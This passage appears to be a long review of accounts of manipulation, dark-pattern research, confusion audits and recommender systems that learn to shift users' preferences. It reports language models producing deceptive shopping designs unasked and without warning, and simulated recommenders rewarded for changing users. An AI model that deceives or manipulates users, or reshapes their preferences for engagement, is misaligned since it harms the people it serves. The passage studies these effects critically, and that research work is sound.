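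The Headspace question is easier to answer for a system like Sharely's than for a person. The network keeps whatever raises its score. If the score doesn't depend on whether users see reasons, the network would have kept the same sequence of posts whether or not the posts showed them any.

### Does indifference condemn harmless design?

Suppose a shop tests two shades of blue for its "buy" button and chooses between them only by which sells more. Neither shade gives anyone a reason to buy. This counts as manipulation on the indifference account, and so does much of what shops do with lighting, music and the smell of bread.

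In 2022, Klenk accepted this result, acknowledging that very many economic interactions would count as manipulative. He denied that this makes them wrong, because he doesn't think "manipulation" should imply criticism by definition. His position is consistent, but it makes a finding of manipulation less useful. If nearly every optimized feature is manipulative, someone who discovers that Sharely's feed is manipulative has learned little about it and still has to work out whether it does any harm.

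Two years later, Klenk was less comfortable with how broad the account was. He acknowledges a risk that it would make all generative AI systems count as manipulative, which he says would not be helpful because there is plausibly a line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of them. He had already expressed a related doubt in a note to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022). He had once argued that machines are manipulative because they can't care about our reasons, but in the note he is no longer sure whether this makes them manipulative or just means that they aren't the kind of thing that can be either manipulative or non-manipulative.

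We could narrow the account by asking whether anything in the process could have stopped a feature that worked by misleading people. Suppose the shop also asks a sample of customers whether they understood what they were buying, and drops any design that confuses them, even if it sells more. Its choice of design then depends partly on whether customers can see their reasons. This check would allow the shade of blue but rule out a hidden fee. The amendment isn't Klenk's, but it would let a company answer the charge of indifference by producing records of the higher-scoring designs it rejected because they misled people. Telos has no such records in the story.

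### Manipulated behavior as the result of injustice

Klenk's indifference account describes what manipulators do. His *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that being manipulated needs a separate account, on which a person's behavior (including beliefs and feelings) is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. For example, Iago wrongs Othello, and this explains why Othello believes that Desdemona is unfaithful. If a bad dream had given Othello the same belief, his story would be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, his belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it.

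The words "in the right way" exclude cases like one from the philosopher David Enoch. Kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and comes to love it. The kidnapping is an injustice and causes her passion, but the passion isn't manipulated. Klenk's explanation is that she would have developed it in similar circumstances without any injustice.

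This account doesn't need a manipulator, and Klenk uses it to argue that technology can leave people manipulated even if no technology can manipulate. If people are entitled to the truth, a recommender system that makes falsehoods more likely to be believed contributes to violating that entitlement, which may explain why some people think the 2020 American election was rigged. But Klenk also concludes that a city's architecture manipulates citizens when its overpasses are built so low that they keep those citizens from reaching a public beach, though most people would say that it excludes them.

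The two accounts are also hard to reconcile. In another note, Klenk considers a chess game in which Iago makes moves to persuade Othello that he will attack on one side of the board, and then attacks on the other. Klenk says this is not manipulation, because the rules of chess don't require a player to care whether his opponent sees his reasons. Yet it seems to satisfy both parts of the 2022 definition. To exclude it, Klenk would have to add that a manipulator violates some norm, which would make it harder to maintain that "manipulation" is a neutral term.

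### Risk to autonomy

Graff avoids these disputes by taking no position on whether the influence that worries him is manipulation. On his view, online influence is wrongful if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something else outweighs the wrong. He sees this as a form of negligence. A housing company whose neglect causes a building to collapse on its tenants is in the wrong, whatever it intended. Whoever is responsible for exposing people to asbestos has wronged them even if we never learn whether the asbestos caused a particular person's cancer.

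Graff uses "autonomy" to mean personal autonomy, roughly being in control of one's own life, and he gives two conditions for it. The first is that people must be able to act for good reasons. Someone with a toothache has a good reason to visit a dentist who could stop it, even if that reason hasn't occurred to them. If the dentist bribed her way through dental school and has no idea how to help, a patient who visits her acts on what only looks like a good reason. False news stories can put social media users in the same position. An advertisement aimed at an irrational fear can get someone to act against reasons they already accept.

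Graff's other condition is that people's decisions must cohere with their commitments and plans. On most evenings Alice has several sensible options. Once she has decided to learn French, though, she has a new reason to study. She is free to give up French, but she should do so knowingly. One night at a concert hardly affects her autonomy. Graff is concerned that her free evenings will go to whatever Sharely advertises if it repeatedly advertises to her at low moments.

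The coherence condition explains how giving someone a good reason can be wrong. Graff adapts an example of Noggle's, in which an acquaintance describes starving children in Rwanda vividly enough to make him feel how much their suffering matters. This seems innocent. But suppose Noggle has little money to give and has decided, after long thought, to spend it on protecting the environment. If the acquaintance knows this and brings up the children anyway, his behavior looks worse, though the children's hunger is still as good a reason to give.

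Sharely has no information about Alice's French. Graff answers that Telos doesn't need to know users' plans to predict that its network will draw many of them away from those plans. The network will use any mood that raises its score, and it can detect moods from signs a person would miss, such as scrolling and cursor movements. Graff cites an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

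The view is strongest when a platform is open about what it is doing. Suppose Sharely tells Alice that her activity suggests she would like more active evenings, and on reflection she agrees. She now has a reason and knows what it is, so it is hard to say that Sharely has deceived her or bypassed her judgment. But if Sharely does this every time she feels low, she still won't learn French, and Graff can explain what is wrong with that.

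The main difficulty is the word "predictably". We can condemn a single exposure to asbestos without tracing its effects because researchers have already established what asbestos does to people. No comparable findings exist for autonomy. Graff accepts that his comparison works only if people generally exercise autonomy better away from social media. He describes his examples as mostly illustrative, leaves a thorough review of the evidence to future work, and notes that findings on social media and self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive. Until someone measures the risk against a baseline, such as a different feed or no platform at all, Telos can reply that it is no greater than the risk from television or from having sociable friends.

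Measuring it would also be awkward, because a feed may change the plans it interferes with. Graff suggests that if Alice keeps failing to study, she may begin to doubt that she wants to learn French, and eventually stop thinking of herself as curious about languages. If a researcher asks about her plans at that point, they will match how she spends her evenings, so the researcher would need to have asked before she started using Sharely.

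We also need to know what Telos could refrain from doing. For example, it could stop rewarding the network for advertisement clicks or stop feeding it signs of users' moods. To show that the risk was avoidable, a researcher would have to compare Sharely with a version with one of these changes.

### Choices people would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a test for AI-generated text and wants to hold such text to stricter standards than we apply to people. A political campaign might use a language model to write a different message to every voter, and some might mislead people without the staff knowing. We tolerate a car company that advertises its own safety award and leaves out a rival's more credible one, partly because we have learned to expect this from advertisers. An AI system that can write individually to millions of people might do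 far more damage with equally true statements.

Tarsney defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behavior away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, she has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is.

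Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that an experimenter could closely approximate them with real people. The person sees only publicly available information, has limited time, and need not reason well or draw the right conclusions. She judges what would be appropriate in her actual circumstances, which can differ from what she would do under these conditions. For example, someone who already has all the facts has no need to look anything up, but she might well advise her less informed self to do so.

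A statement is manipulative if it tends to make a person pick a different option from the one she would have picked without it, and if, from the semi-ideal point of view, she would regard the new option as worse. Applying this test does not require establishing the system's goals or whether the person noticed what was happening. Tarsney agrees with Klenk that manipulation need not be covert.

Tarsney relies on the person's own endorsement to rule out paternalism. If the standard were what is really good for people, an AI system could satisfy it by hiding evidence of a vaccine's side effects from people who might overreact, or by exaggerating how quickly exercise improves health. Someone would also have to decide what is good for people, and he expects this would be the system's developers or regulators. His test works best on the car advertisement, where every sentence is true but the buyer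 would have chosen differently if she had seen the rival's award.

### Who can determine what people would endorse

Tarsney says researchers could run the test by comparing what people choose without the AI system, what they choose after reading its output, and what they endorse once they have the information and time they need. They would have to repeat this for many people and many kinds of choice, which he calls "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply adapt a model into new versions that would each need evaluation. He suggests training other AI systems to recognize misleading statements, partly on the results of a smaller number of careful experiments. The quality of those experiments would limit how well the trained systems could judge.

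Even in a well-funded experiment, someone has to decide which information is relevant, what order to present it in and how to word it. The wording alone may change what people choose, as with the survival figures for surgery. Giving people all the information therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer about what they would endorse, and whoever prepares the material could influence the result.

The conditions also leave out mood. Alice's problem was dissatisfaction more than ignorance, and she could read everything about the concert and still feel just as low. Enough time to think might solve this if it includes a night's sleep. But ten minutes might seem like plenty for deciding whether to buy a concert ticket, and she would probably still want to go afterwards.

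Another objection is that the test can't distinguish manipulation from error. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes this point about Tarsney's parallel definition of deceptive statements. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, when none does. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to one of the forums as proof. She now has a belief she would reject if she had all the information, so the statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, although the model has only passed on a mistake. Similarly, a chatbot that sends someone across town for nothing by giving the wrong opening hours for a shop would have made a manipulative statement.

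Tarsney could accept this, since he is proposing a standard for AI systems and is willing to stretch the ordinary meaning of the words. A voter misled by accident is still misled, but the cause matters to whoever has to fix the system. Better information may correct a mistake about opening hours, whereas a system that learned to mislead because it was rewarded for it will probably keep misleading until someone changes what it is rewarded for.

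### Alice's evening under each account

The indifference account is the quickest to apply. Telos doesn't reward its network for anything that depends on whether users see reasons for what they do. The advertisement may have given Alice a reason to go out, since she vaguely liked the band, but that isn't why the network showed it to her. On Klenk's functional version of the account, the feed is therefore manipulative, and it would be just as manipulative if she had loved the concert.

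Even if we combine the explanatory condition with an account of harmful influence like Barnhill's, we can't tell whether the case counts as manipulation until we know whether the photos got clicks by impairing earlier users' judgment.

Graff asks whether Telos acted wrongly in releasing a feed of this kind, regardless of what happened to Alice that evening. He thinks Telos did, because the danger to users like her was predictable. To support this with more than a plausible argument, someone would have to show that people with such a feed abandon their plans, or act for bad reasons, substantially more often than they otherwise would.

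We have to stretch Tarsney's test a little to apply it here, because it covers statements and Alice was mostly looking at photos. Without the feed, she would have stayed at home and worked on her French. A researcher could tell her what the tickets cost, remind her of her plans, explain how Sharely chose the posts she saw, and ask her the next day which evening she would rather have had. If people like Alice tend to say they would rather have stayed in, the feed was manipulative.

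The accounts also disagree about Brandon's chance invitation, sent while Alice was feeling low. It isn't manipulative under the explanatory condition or on Graff's own view, since Brandon couldn't have predicted the effect on her. On Klenk's account, it depends on how he chose his words. A plain invitation gives Alice reasons to come by telling her what is on and who is going, but calling her boring until she agrees would be manipulative if he did it only because it works. Tarsney's test gives the same result for Brandon's message and the feed if both lead Alice to the same regretted choice. He would answer that the test is meant for machines, but a message written by a program with as little information about her mood as Brandon had would still fail it.

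An investigator with only Telos's documents can apply the indifference account, because the documents describe what the network is rewarded for. The other accounts require evidence about users or about what users are entitled to.

| Account | Verdict on Sharely | Evidence needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory condition, combined with harmful influence | Manipulation if the photos raised clicks partly by impairing users' judgment | Why users clicked, from their own reports or measures of mood; whether the sequence persists when the network's reward changes |
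| Indifference, in its functional version | Manipulation | What the system rewards; any record of rejecting a higher-scoring design because it misled people |
| Manipulated behavior as the result of injustice | Open until someone names a right of Alice's that Sharely violated | An account of users' rights; whether Alice would have bought the tickets without the violation |
| Risk to autonomy | Wrongful if such feeds predictably make users substantially less autonomous, whether or not this is manipulation | Users' plans from before they joined; a comparison with another feed or none; what Telos could have foreseen and changed |
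| Endorsement under semi-ideal conditions | Manipulative if people like Alice tend to make choices they would not endorse | What users choose without the feed, what they choose with it, and what they endorse after receiving information and time to think |

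## Shopping sites and consent notices: manipulative design selected by testing

Online shops and cookie notices are easier to study than a feed like Sharely's, because a researcher can see the whole design and the visitor's decision often takes only one or two clicks. Researchers have counted dark patterns on thousands of these pages and tested how some of them affect people's choices. Companies also test different versions of these pages, usually to find out which sells more, so dark patterns can spread without anyone planning them.

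### What makes a design a dark pattern

Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010 on a website of the same name. He described them as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying something or signing up for it, and listed twelve types. In a bait and switch, the user sets out to do one thing and something unwanted happens instead. In confirmshaming, the site words the button for declining an offer to make people feel guilty about pressing it.

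In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) compared 19 definitions of dark patterns from research papers, official reports and legislation. By their count, eight require intent by the designer. Another eight, including Brignull's, don't mention the designer's role. The remaining three refer to designers who abuse their knowledge of human behavior.

The count of eight may be slightly too high. It includes a US congressional bill, quoted in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), that would have prohibited designs with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices. A company could break that rule without intending to impair anyone's choices. The count also includes the definition in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021), which covers interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse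 or manipulate users. A company that keeps a confusing page after reading complaints about it is confusing people knowingly, even if it built the page for some other reason. But the definition doesn't apply if nobody at the company ever learns of the confusion.

Some definitions of dark patterns don't fit the examples given with them. Brignull defined dark patterns as tricks, but confirmshaming, one of his examples, usually hides nothing. A 2018 taxonomy by Gray and colleagues defined them as deceptive but included nagging, which can be honest. Philosophers have the same difficulty defining manipulation, since some cases involve trickery and others only pressure.

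Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer therefore describe six attributes that a dark pattern may have, instead of proposing a twentieth definition. It can make one option harder to choose than another, remove options that users should have, treat some groups of users worse than others, hide how it influences people, create false beliefs, or conceal information until it is too late to be useful. They also give four reasons to object to a design: it leaves individual users worse off, it harms people collectively (for example by weakening competition), it interferes with the aims of regulation, or it undermines individual autonomy.

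A design can bypass a customer's choice without harming her. Suppose a shop adds cheap and useful insurance to her order without telling her. She may be better off, but she didn't choose the insurance. A researcher would have to find out what the insurance was worth to her to show that the design harmed her, but would only need to find out whether she knew about it to show that the design bypassed her choice.

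### Counting dark patterns in 11,000 shops

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, measured how common these designs were on shopping websites. They started with a list of 361,102 popular websites, used a commercial classification service to pick out the shops, and kept the 19,455 in English. A crawler (a program that visits web pages automatically) then searched each shop for products and found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 sites. Another program acted like an ordinary customer, choosing a size or color, putting the product in the cart and going on to the checkout, while saving the text and taking screenshots.

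This produced about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates, counting messages that differed only in a number as the same, and used software to group the remaining 1.3 million by their wording. They then identified the dark patterns by hand. One researcher went through the 10,277 groups and kept 1,768 that looked relevant. Two researchers separately judged 200 of these and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then judged the rest.

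They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or about 11 percent of the shops. More popular shops were more likely to have them.

| Category | What the shop does | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Says that stock is low or demand is high | 679 |
| Urgency | Shows a countdown timer or says that an offer ends soon | 481 |
| Social proof | Reports what other customers are viewing or buying, or shows testimonials of unclear origin | 325 |
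| Misdirection | Shames people who decline, words a question confusingly, or steers them to a costlier version | 270 |
| Obstruction | Makes a service easy to join and hard to cancel | 31 |
| Sneaking | Adds products to the cart, reveals charges late, or hides that a payment will recur | 26 |
| Forced action | Makes people create an account or share information to finish a task | 6 |

Low-stock messages alone account for 632 instances and countdown timers for 393. Both are also easy for a program to find by reading text. Sneaking, which can leave customers with purchases they don't know about, is much rarer in the data, perhaps partly because the crawler often failed to reach the checkout. In a check of 100 product pages, it succeeded on only 66.

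Mathur and colleagues also looked for outright deception. Their program revisited sites that had changing messages, once every four hours for five days, to check, for example, whether a timer restarted after reaching zero. They identified 234 instances of deception on 183 sites. More than 40 percent of the countdown timers they found either reset or made no difference to the offer. This is some of the firmest evidence in the study, because we can show that a deadline was false without knowing a customer's state of mind.

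It is less clear who was responsible for the deception. The researchers found 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, and two of them openly advertised features that enabled deceptive messages. A shop owner who installs such a product may not know its messages are false, though someone at the supplier presumably does.

The study reports its total as a lower bound because it covered only text on a sample of pages and would have missed a "decline" button in pale gray. The total is a lower bound only if everything counted is a dark pattern. A true message that two coats are left can help a customer who wants one, and a crawler usually can't check the shop's stock. A crawler also can't determine whether the message changed what anyone bought or why the shop adopted it, and the explanatory condition depends on both.

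Such counts depend heavily on definitions and methods. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer report that another team found at least one dark pattern in more than 95 percent of 200 popular Android apps. That is nearly nine times the rate found for shopping sites, but the two teams looked at different things in different ways, so the rates can't be compared directly.

### Automated detection and AI-written pages

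More recent tools automate some of the judging. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) reports interviews in which people who work in regulation heard about three approaches. In the simplest, members of the public send screenshots to a website that shames the companies involved. For the second, researchers have trained machine learning models on screenshots that people labeled as containing or not containing dark patterns. The third gives a large language model documents about dark patterns and asks it to apply them to new screenshots and explain its answer. Both kinds of model only flag possible dark patterns, and a regulator still has to establish that a design breaks a rule.

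These indicators can be unreliable. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested how well language models could spot dark patterns for web agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on websites. The models correctly identified a dark pattern at some point in at least 63 percent of the tasks that contained one. Accuracy on individual steps ranged from 32 to 71 percent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash on both measures. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Neither measure shows how often a model would flag an innocent page, which matters a great deal to anyone scanning thousands of shops. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) considers whether agents could carry out the audits themselves.

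AI has also become a source of dark patterns. *SusBench* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 consistently built websites with dark patterns that the developer had not asked for, and gave no warning about them. *Deception at Scale* (2025) examined about a thousand shopping interface components, of 15 types, written by language models. With an ordinary prompt, more than half contained at least one deceptive design. Prompts that mentioned business interests, such as larger orders or returning visitors, increased the number. Prompts that mentioned users' interests reduced it, but none by as much as the business prompts had increased it.

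A developer who asks a model for a checkout page that encourages larger orders hasn't asked it to mislead customers, and may not notice that the page does. A likely explanation for the misleading design is that the model learned from existing websites, where such designs are common. This raises the same difficulty for the explanatory condition as the language model that picks up guilt trips from internet text. A company could also ship the page without testing it, and its records would then contain no evidence of why the design is there.

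### What the experiments found

To learn how a design affects people's choices, researchers have to vary the design and compare what people choose. Luguri and Strahilevitz did this with nearly 2,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's adult population. After participants answered questions about privacy, the researchers told them they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan that would be free at first and then carry a monthly fee. They randomly assigned each participant one of three ways to decline the plan.

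The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild condition, the first screen let people accept, which was marked as recommended, or see other options. Those who asked for other options could decline only by stating that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive condition added several screens about identity theft, each with a forced wait, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

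About 11 percent of the control group kept the plan, compared with 26 percent in the mild condition and 42 percent in the aggressive one. People were assigned to the conditions at random, so the design is the best explanation of the difference. About 15 of every 100 people who saw the mild version accepted the plan but would have declined it on a plain page. Some of those 15 may have been glad to have the plan, so the experiment doesn't show that all of them chose badly. However, roughly tripling the monthly fee did not significantly change how many people accepted, which suggests that many of them were not weighing the price.

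The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one caused no comparable backlash. A company that tracked sales and complaints would therefore have reason to drop the aggressive design and keep the mild one, so customer annoyance is a poor warning sign for the designs most likely to survive. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones.

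The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a follow-up study by Strahilevitz and three colleagues on whether people protect themselves if they care enough, and whether distraction makes them more vulnerable. The researchers built dark patterns into the privacy settings of a mock video-streaming site and told participants to protect their privacy as much as possible. The designs still led many of them to give up information.

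Nouwens and colleagues studied consent notices, which ask visitors to a website to agree to tracking. European law requires this consent to be freely and clearly given. The researchers collected the notices of 680 popular British sites that used one of five common consent tools. They counted a notice as minimally compliant with the law if it required an explicit action, made refusing as easy as accepting, and had no optional boxes ticked in advance. Only 11.8 percent passed. Half of the sites had no "reject all" button, and 56 percent ticked optional boxes in advance.

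They then tested eight designs on 40 people in the United States, where real notices were less likely to interfere. A browser extension added notices to the websites participants visited in their normal browsing, and every participant answered each design four times. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. People ignored banners more often than notices that blocked the page, but the type of notice made no difference to the answers they gave.

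The sample was small and young, and most participants had a university degree, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. But the study has an advantage over Luguri and Strahilevitz's because every participant saw every notice, so the difference can't be due to one group caring more about privacy than another. The same people gave different answers depending on where a button was. At least some of those answers can't have expressed a settled preference about tracking, and a website's operators couldn't tell which from the clicks alone.

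An earlier experiment that Nouwens and colleagues cite found an even larger effect. When a notice offered several options, 0.16 percent of visitors accepted if the boxes started empty, and 83.55 percent if the site had ticked them in advance. Few people would infer from this that most visitors wanted to be tracked, but a company that looked only at the consent rate could easily conclude that the notice with ticked boxes was much better.

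### How a test can select a dark pattern

A company can adopt a dark pattern through A/B testing without anyone proposing one. Suppose a search company tests a smaller "Sponsored" label on its advertisements because a designer thinks the page looks cluttered. Clicks on advertisements go up, perhaps because people can no longer tell which results are advertisements, and the company keeps the new label. If an even smaller label gets more clicks in the next test, the company will keep that too.

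In early 2020, Google changed how it labeled advertisements in search, making them hard to distinguish from ordinary results, then reversed the change after public criticism. People could object because everyone could see the change. If a company shows a hundred versions of a page to different customers, there may be no single version for the public to criticize.

Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that dark patterns have spread because of companies' private A/B tests. In *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the complexity of app development can lead developers to create manipulative interfaces unintentionally. In *Deception by Design* (2020), the law professor Lauren Willis makes the stronger claim that when deceiving customers is profitable, algorithms that optimize only for profit will inevitably produce deception, even if no human wants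 it.

"Inevitably" is too strong for many systems now in use. An algorithm can select a deceptive page only if one is among the versions it tries. Deception may also be unprofitable in the long run, because deceived customers ask for refunds or leave. A company could reduce the problem by measuring how many customers stay for a year, although this won't help much if they stay because they haven't noticed the charge or can't work out how to cancel.

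The limit on the number of versions matters less as software takes over the writing. deceptive.design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* notes that Facebook and Google already let businesses upload a range of advertisements for automatic testing. It compares this optimization to Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that cares only about making paper clips and decides it would be better if there were no humans. The comparison is weak for a tool that picks the best of ten advertisements, but it fits better if a language model continually writes new versions, particularly when, as in *Deception at Scale*, more than half of what it writes is deceptive in some way to begin with.

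### A test that counts 400 extra sales

A hypothetical shop sells coffee and offers a monthly subscription. On its plain page, customers have to tick a box to subscribe. A designer suggests ticking the box in advance, since many customers reorder every month and this would save them a click. The shop shows each version to 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. Later, someone asks every subscriber whether they know they bought a subscription.

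| | Plain page | Pre-ticked page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Sign-ups | 500 | 900 | +400 |
| Subscribers who know | 450 | 540 | +90 |
| Subscribers who don't know | 50 | 360 | +310 |
| Share who don't know | 10% | 40% | +30 points |

An ordinary A/B test measures only sign-ups. The pre-ticked page produced 400 more sign-ups, an increase of 80 percent, and the team will probably conclude that customers like subscriptions. But in 310 of those 400 extra sales, the customers did not know they were subscribing. Nobody at the shop lied or tried to confuse anyone, and the team could not tell from the test results that the page had confused customers.

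The indifference account would count the pre-ticked box as manipulative if the shop chose it only for its sales. The explanatory condition is harder to apply, even with these figures. Confusion accounts for more than three quarters of the pre-ticked page's lead, which seems enough to say that the box is there partly because it confuses people. Yet the page would still have won by 90 sales if the shop had counted only the subscribers who knew they were subscribing. The confusion was therefore necessary for the shop to keep the box if the shop changes its pages only for a gain of at least 100 sales, but not if any gain is enough.

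This also means the shop can't solve the problem by optimizing for knowing sales, because the pre-ticked page has more of those too. Refunds alone wouldn't help either. If each knowing subscriber is worth $10 and the shop has to refund everyone who didn't know, the plain page earns $4,500 and the pre-ticked page $5,400. For the plain page to be more profitable, each unknowing sale would have to cost the shop more than about $2.90 on top of the refund ($900 divided by 310).

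### Willis's remedy: ask the customers

Willis wants the law to create this kind of cost. In a 2015 article, *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, she proposed performance standards for customers' comprehension, which she has since developed into audits and caps. *Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018), a study for Australia's financial regulator, defines a confusion audit as a test of a representative sample of a firm's actual customers, which independent experts run or closely supervise. It tests whether customers understand key facts, such as what a service costs, what limits its benefits, and whether they have bought anything at all. A confusion cap is the largest share of customers who can get these facts wrong before the firm risks breaking the law.

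Under a cap of 15 percent, the coffee shop could keep the plain page but not the pre-ticked one, unless it found a way to make customers notice the ticked box, such as a message before the first payment. *Is time up for mandated disclosure?* (Willis, 2019) compares caps to limits on pollution, which let a factory decide how to reduce its emissions. Willis argues that firms can test thousands of ways of informing customers, while a regulator can test only a few.

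The audit has to involve real customers because people understand less when they are busy or when someone is selling them something. American regulators spent three years refining mortgage disclosures in a laboratory. When researchers added a salesperson's idle chatter to a simulated sale, understanding of the disclosures fell sharply. Laboratory tests are even less informative about a system that chooses a different page for each customer. As Willis points out, it may be impossible to find test subjects who resemble the people a page was aimed at, or to recreate the moment they saw it. An audit avoids this problem because the auditor doesn't have to know which page each customer saw.

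There is some precedent in the United States, where drug companies that want to sell a medicine without prescription have to show that actual buyers in a trial understand how to use it. Design changes can also reduce confusion. In one experiment that Willis and colleagues describe, a slider on a credit card website let people see the fee for transferring a balance. The proportion who realized there was a fee rose from about a third to nearly three-fifths, which still left about two in five unaware.

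That figure shows why a cap is hard to choose. Some confusion remains on almost any page, including the plain one in the coffee example, where one subscriber in ten didn't know. A 5 percent cap would rule out both pages, and a 50 percent cap would allow both. One could instead compare each page with the clearest practical alternative, but someone has to build that alternative, and firms will disagree with regulators about what is practical.

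The penalty matters too, and a Jotwell review of Willis's 2015 article describes several options. Regulators could use a poor result only to decide whom to investigate, or treat it as unfair or deceptive in itself. In the review, the most elegant option is to stop firms from enforcing any term that customers systematically misunderstand. This would be much harsher on the coffee shop than refunding the 360 confused subscribers, because the shop couldn't enforce the subscription against anyone who joined through the pre-ticked page and would risk losing the other 540 as well.

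Firms can object that they may not have caused the confusion, since a customer may have misread a clear page or believed something a friend said. Willis offers two answers. Courts could presume that a business caused any false belief it benefits from, unless the business proves otherwise. Or they could treat profiting from confusion as unfair, whatever caused it. The second answer is simpler to apply, but it would make the shop responsible for the 50 confused subscribers on its plain page, which few people would call manipulative. Comparing confusion on the two pages is a better way to detect manipulation than measuring it on either page alone.

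Measuring confusion also has problems. A customer who knew about the subscription in March may have forgotten it by June. Customers who don't know they subscribed may also be more likely to ignore a message from the auditor, which would make confusion look rarer than it is. Sample size is less of a problem, because random samples of 200 subscribers from each page would easily distinguish a confusion rate of 10 percent from one of 40 percent, as long as the people who answered were typical. A dishonest firm could also prepare its customers for the auditor's questions, but doing so early enough for them to cancel would achieve what Willis wants.

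In *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* (2020), Hurwitz doubts that new rules should come first. He argues that the worst dark patterns almost certainly break existing consumer law, and that otherwise the market and the design profession should have room to improve. This is plausible for false countdown timers but less so for mild designs, against which Luguri and Strahilevitz found no comparable backlash. Customers can't leave in protest if they don't know they were manipulated.

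Willis accepts that some products are better for customers than any version they could understand. For these, she would let firms show that what they sold suited each customer's circumstances. The exception is sensible, but it requires someone other than the customer to decide what is good for them, which comprehension testing was supposed to avoid.

Consent notices would be an awkward case for this test because the choice of key facts would largely determine which sites look manipulative. The sites that Nouwens and colleagues examined listed a median of 315 outside companies, and where sites described these companies, the descriptions took about half an hour to read on average. If the key facts included who receives the data, almost every visitor would fail the test, even on a site with a prominent "reject all" button, but many more would pass if the only key fact were that they had agreed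 to tracking.

The audit also misses influence that doesn't depend on ignorance. Willis limits her 2020 argument to deception because, in her view, society has not agreed on where fair persuasion ends and other kinds of manipulation begin. A customer who gives in to a confirmshaming button may know exactly what she bought, just as Janice knew why she was canceling her trip to New York. In the coffee example, the 540 knowing subscribers may include people who saw the ticked box, didn't want the subscription and couldn't be bothered to untick it. To find them, an auditor would also have to ask subscribers whether they wanted the subscription.

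This seriously limits the use of comprehension tests on feeds. Alice knew that she was buying two concert tickets and could have said what they cost. An audit of the ticket seller's customers would count her as fully informed. Sharely had spent the evening showing her photos of parties, but it hadn't sold her anything.

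## A simulated recommender that learns to change its users' preferences

An audit of what customers understand can't detect a change in what they want, and a feed that people open every day may cause such a change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to forecast these changes before a company releases a new recommender. They tested the method on simulated users whose reactions they had programmed.

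The concern is with recommenders that companies train with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over many steps. If the reward is engagement, such a recommender has an incentive to influence its users whenever some preferences produce more engagement than others. For example, there may be more videos for one taste than for another, or people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones.

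### When it pays to change a user

Suppose a feed can show a user neutral items or provocative ones. Neutral items get 0.3 clicks a step. Provocative items get 0.2 clicks a step for the first three steps, which change the user's preferences, and 0.5 a step after that. Over T steps (where T is at least three), neutral items get 0.3T clicks in total, and provocative items get 3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (T − 3) = 0.5T − 0.9. The provocative total is larger when 0.2T exceeds 0.9, so changing the user's preferences yields more clicks when T is five or more.

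| Steps | Clicks from neutral items | Clicks from provocative items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 14.1 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks over thirty steps has an incentive to start showing this user provocative items, while one that maximizes only the next click does not. The first will probably learn to show them if it tries them for long enough during training. Its objective doesn't include whether the user is better off afterward.

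Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their theorem covers simple models in which a user can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every strategy that is optimal over a long enough period changes the user.

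Optimizing over a short period isn't necessarily safe. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later reduces users' trust in the site, so a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will show it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not. The 2024 paper notes that YouTube explored longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

### The simulated users and the penalty

In the 2022 simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and the user values an item more the closer it lies to that direction. At each of ten steps, the recommender shows a list of items and the user picks one, partly at random but more often one they like better. The user's preference then moves according to a rule from an economic theory in which people drift toward preferences they expect their surroundings to satisfy, while staying partly attached to the ones they have. For example, someone who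 expects to see a lot of football would come to like football a little more.

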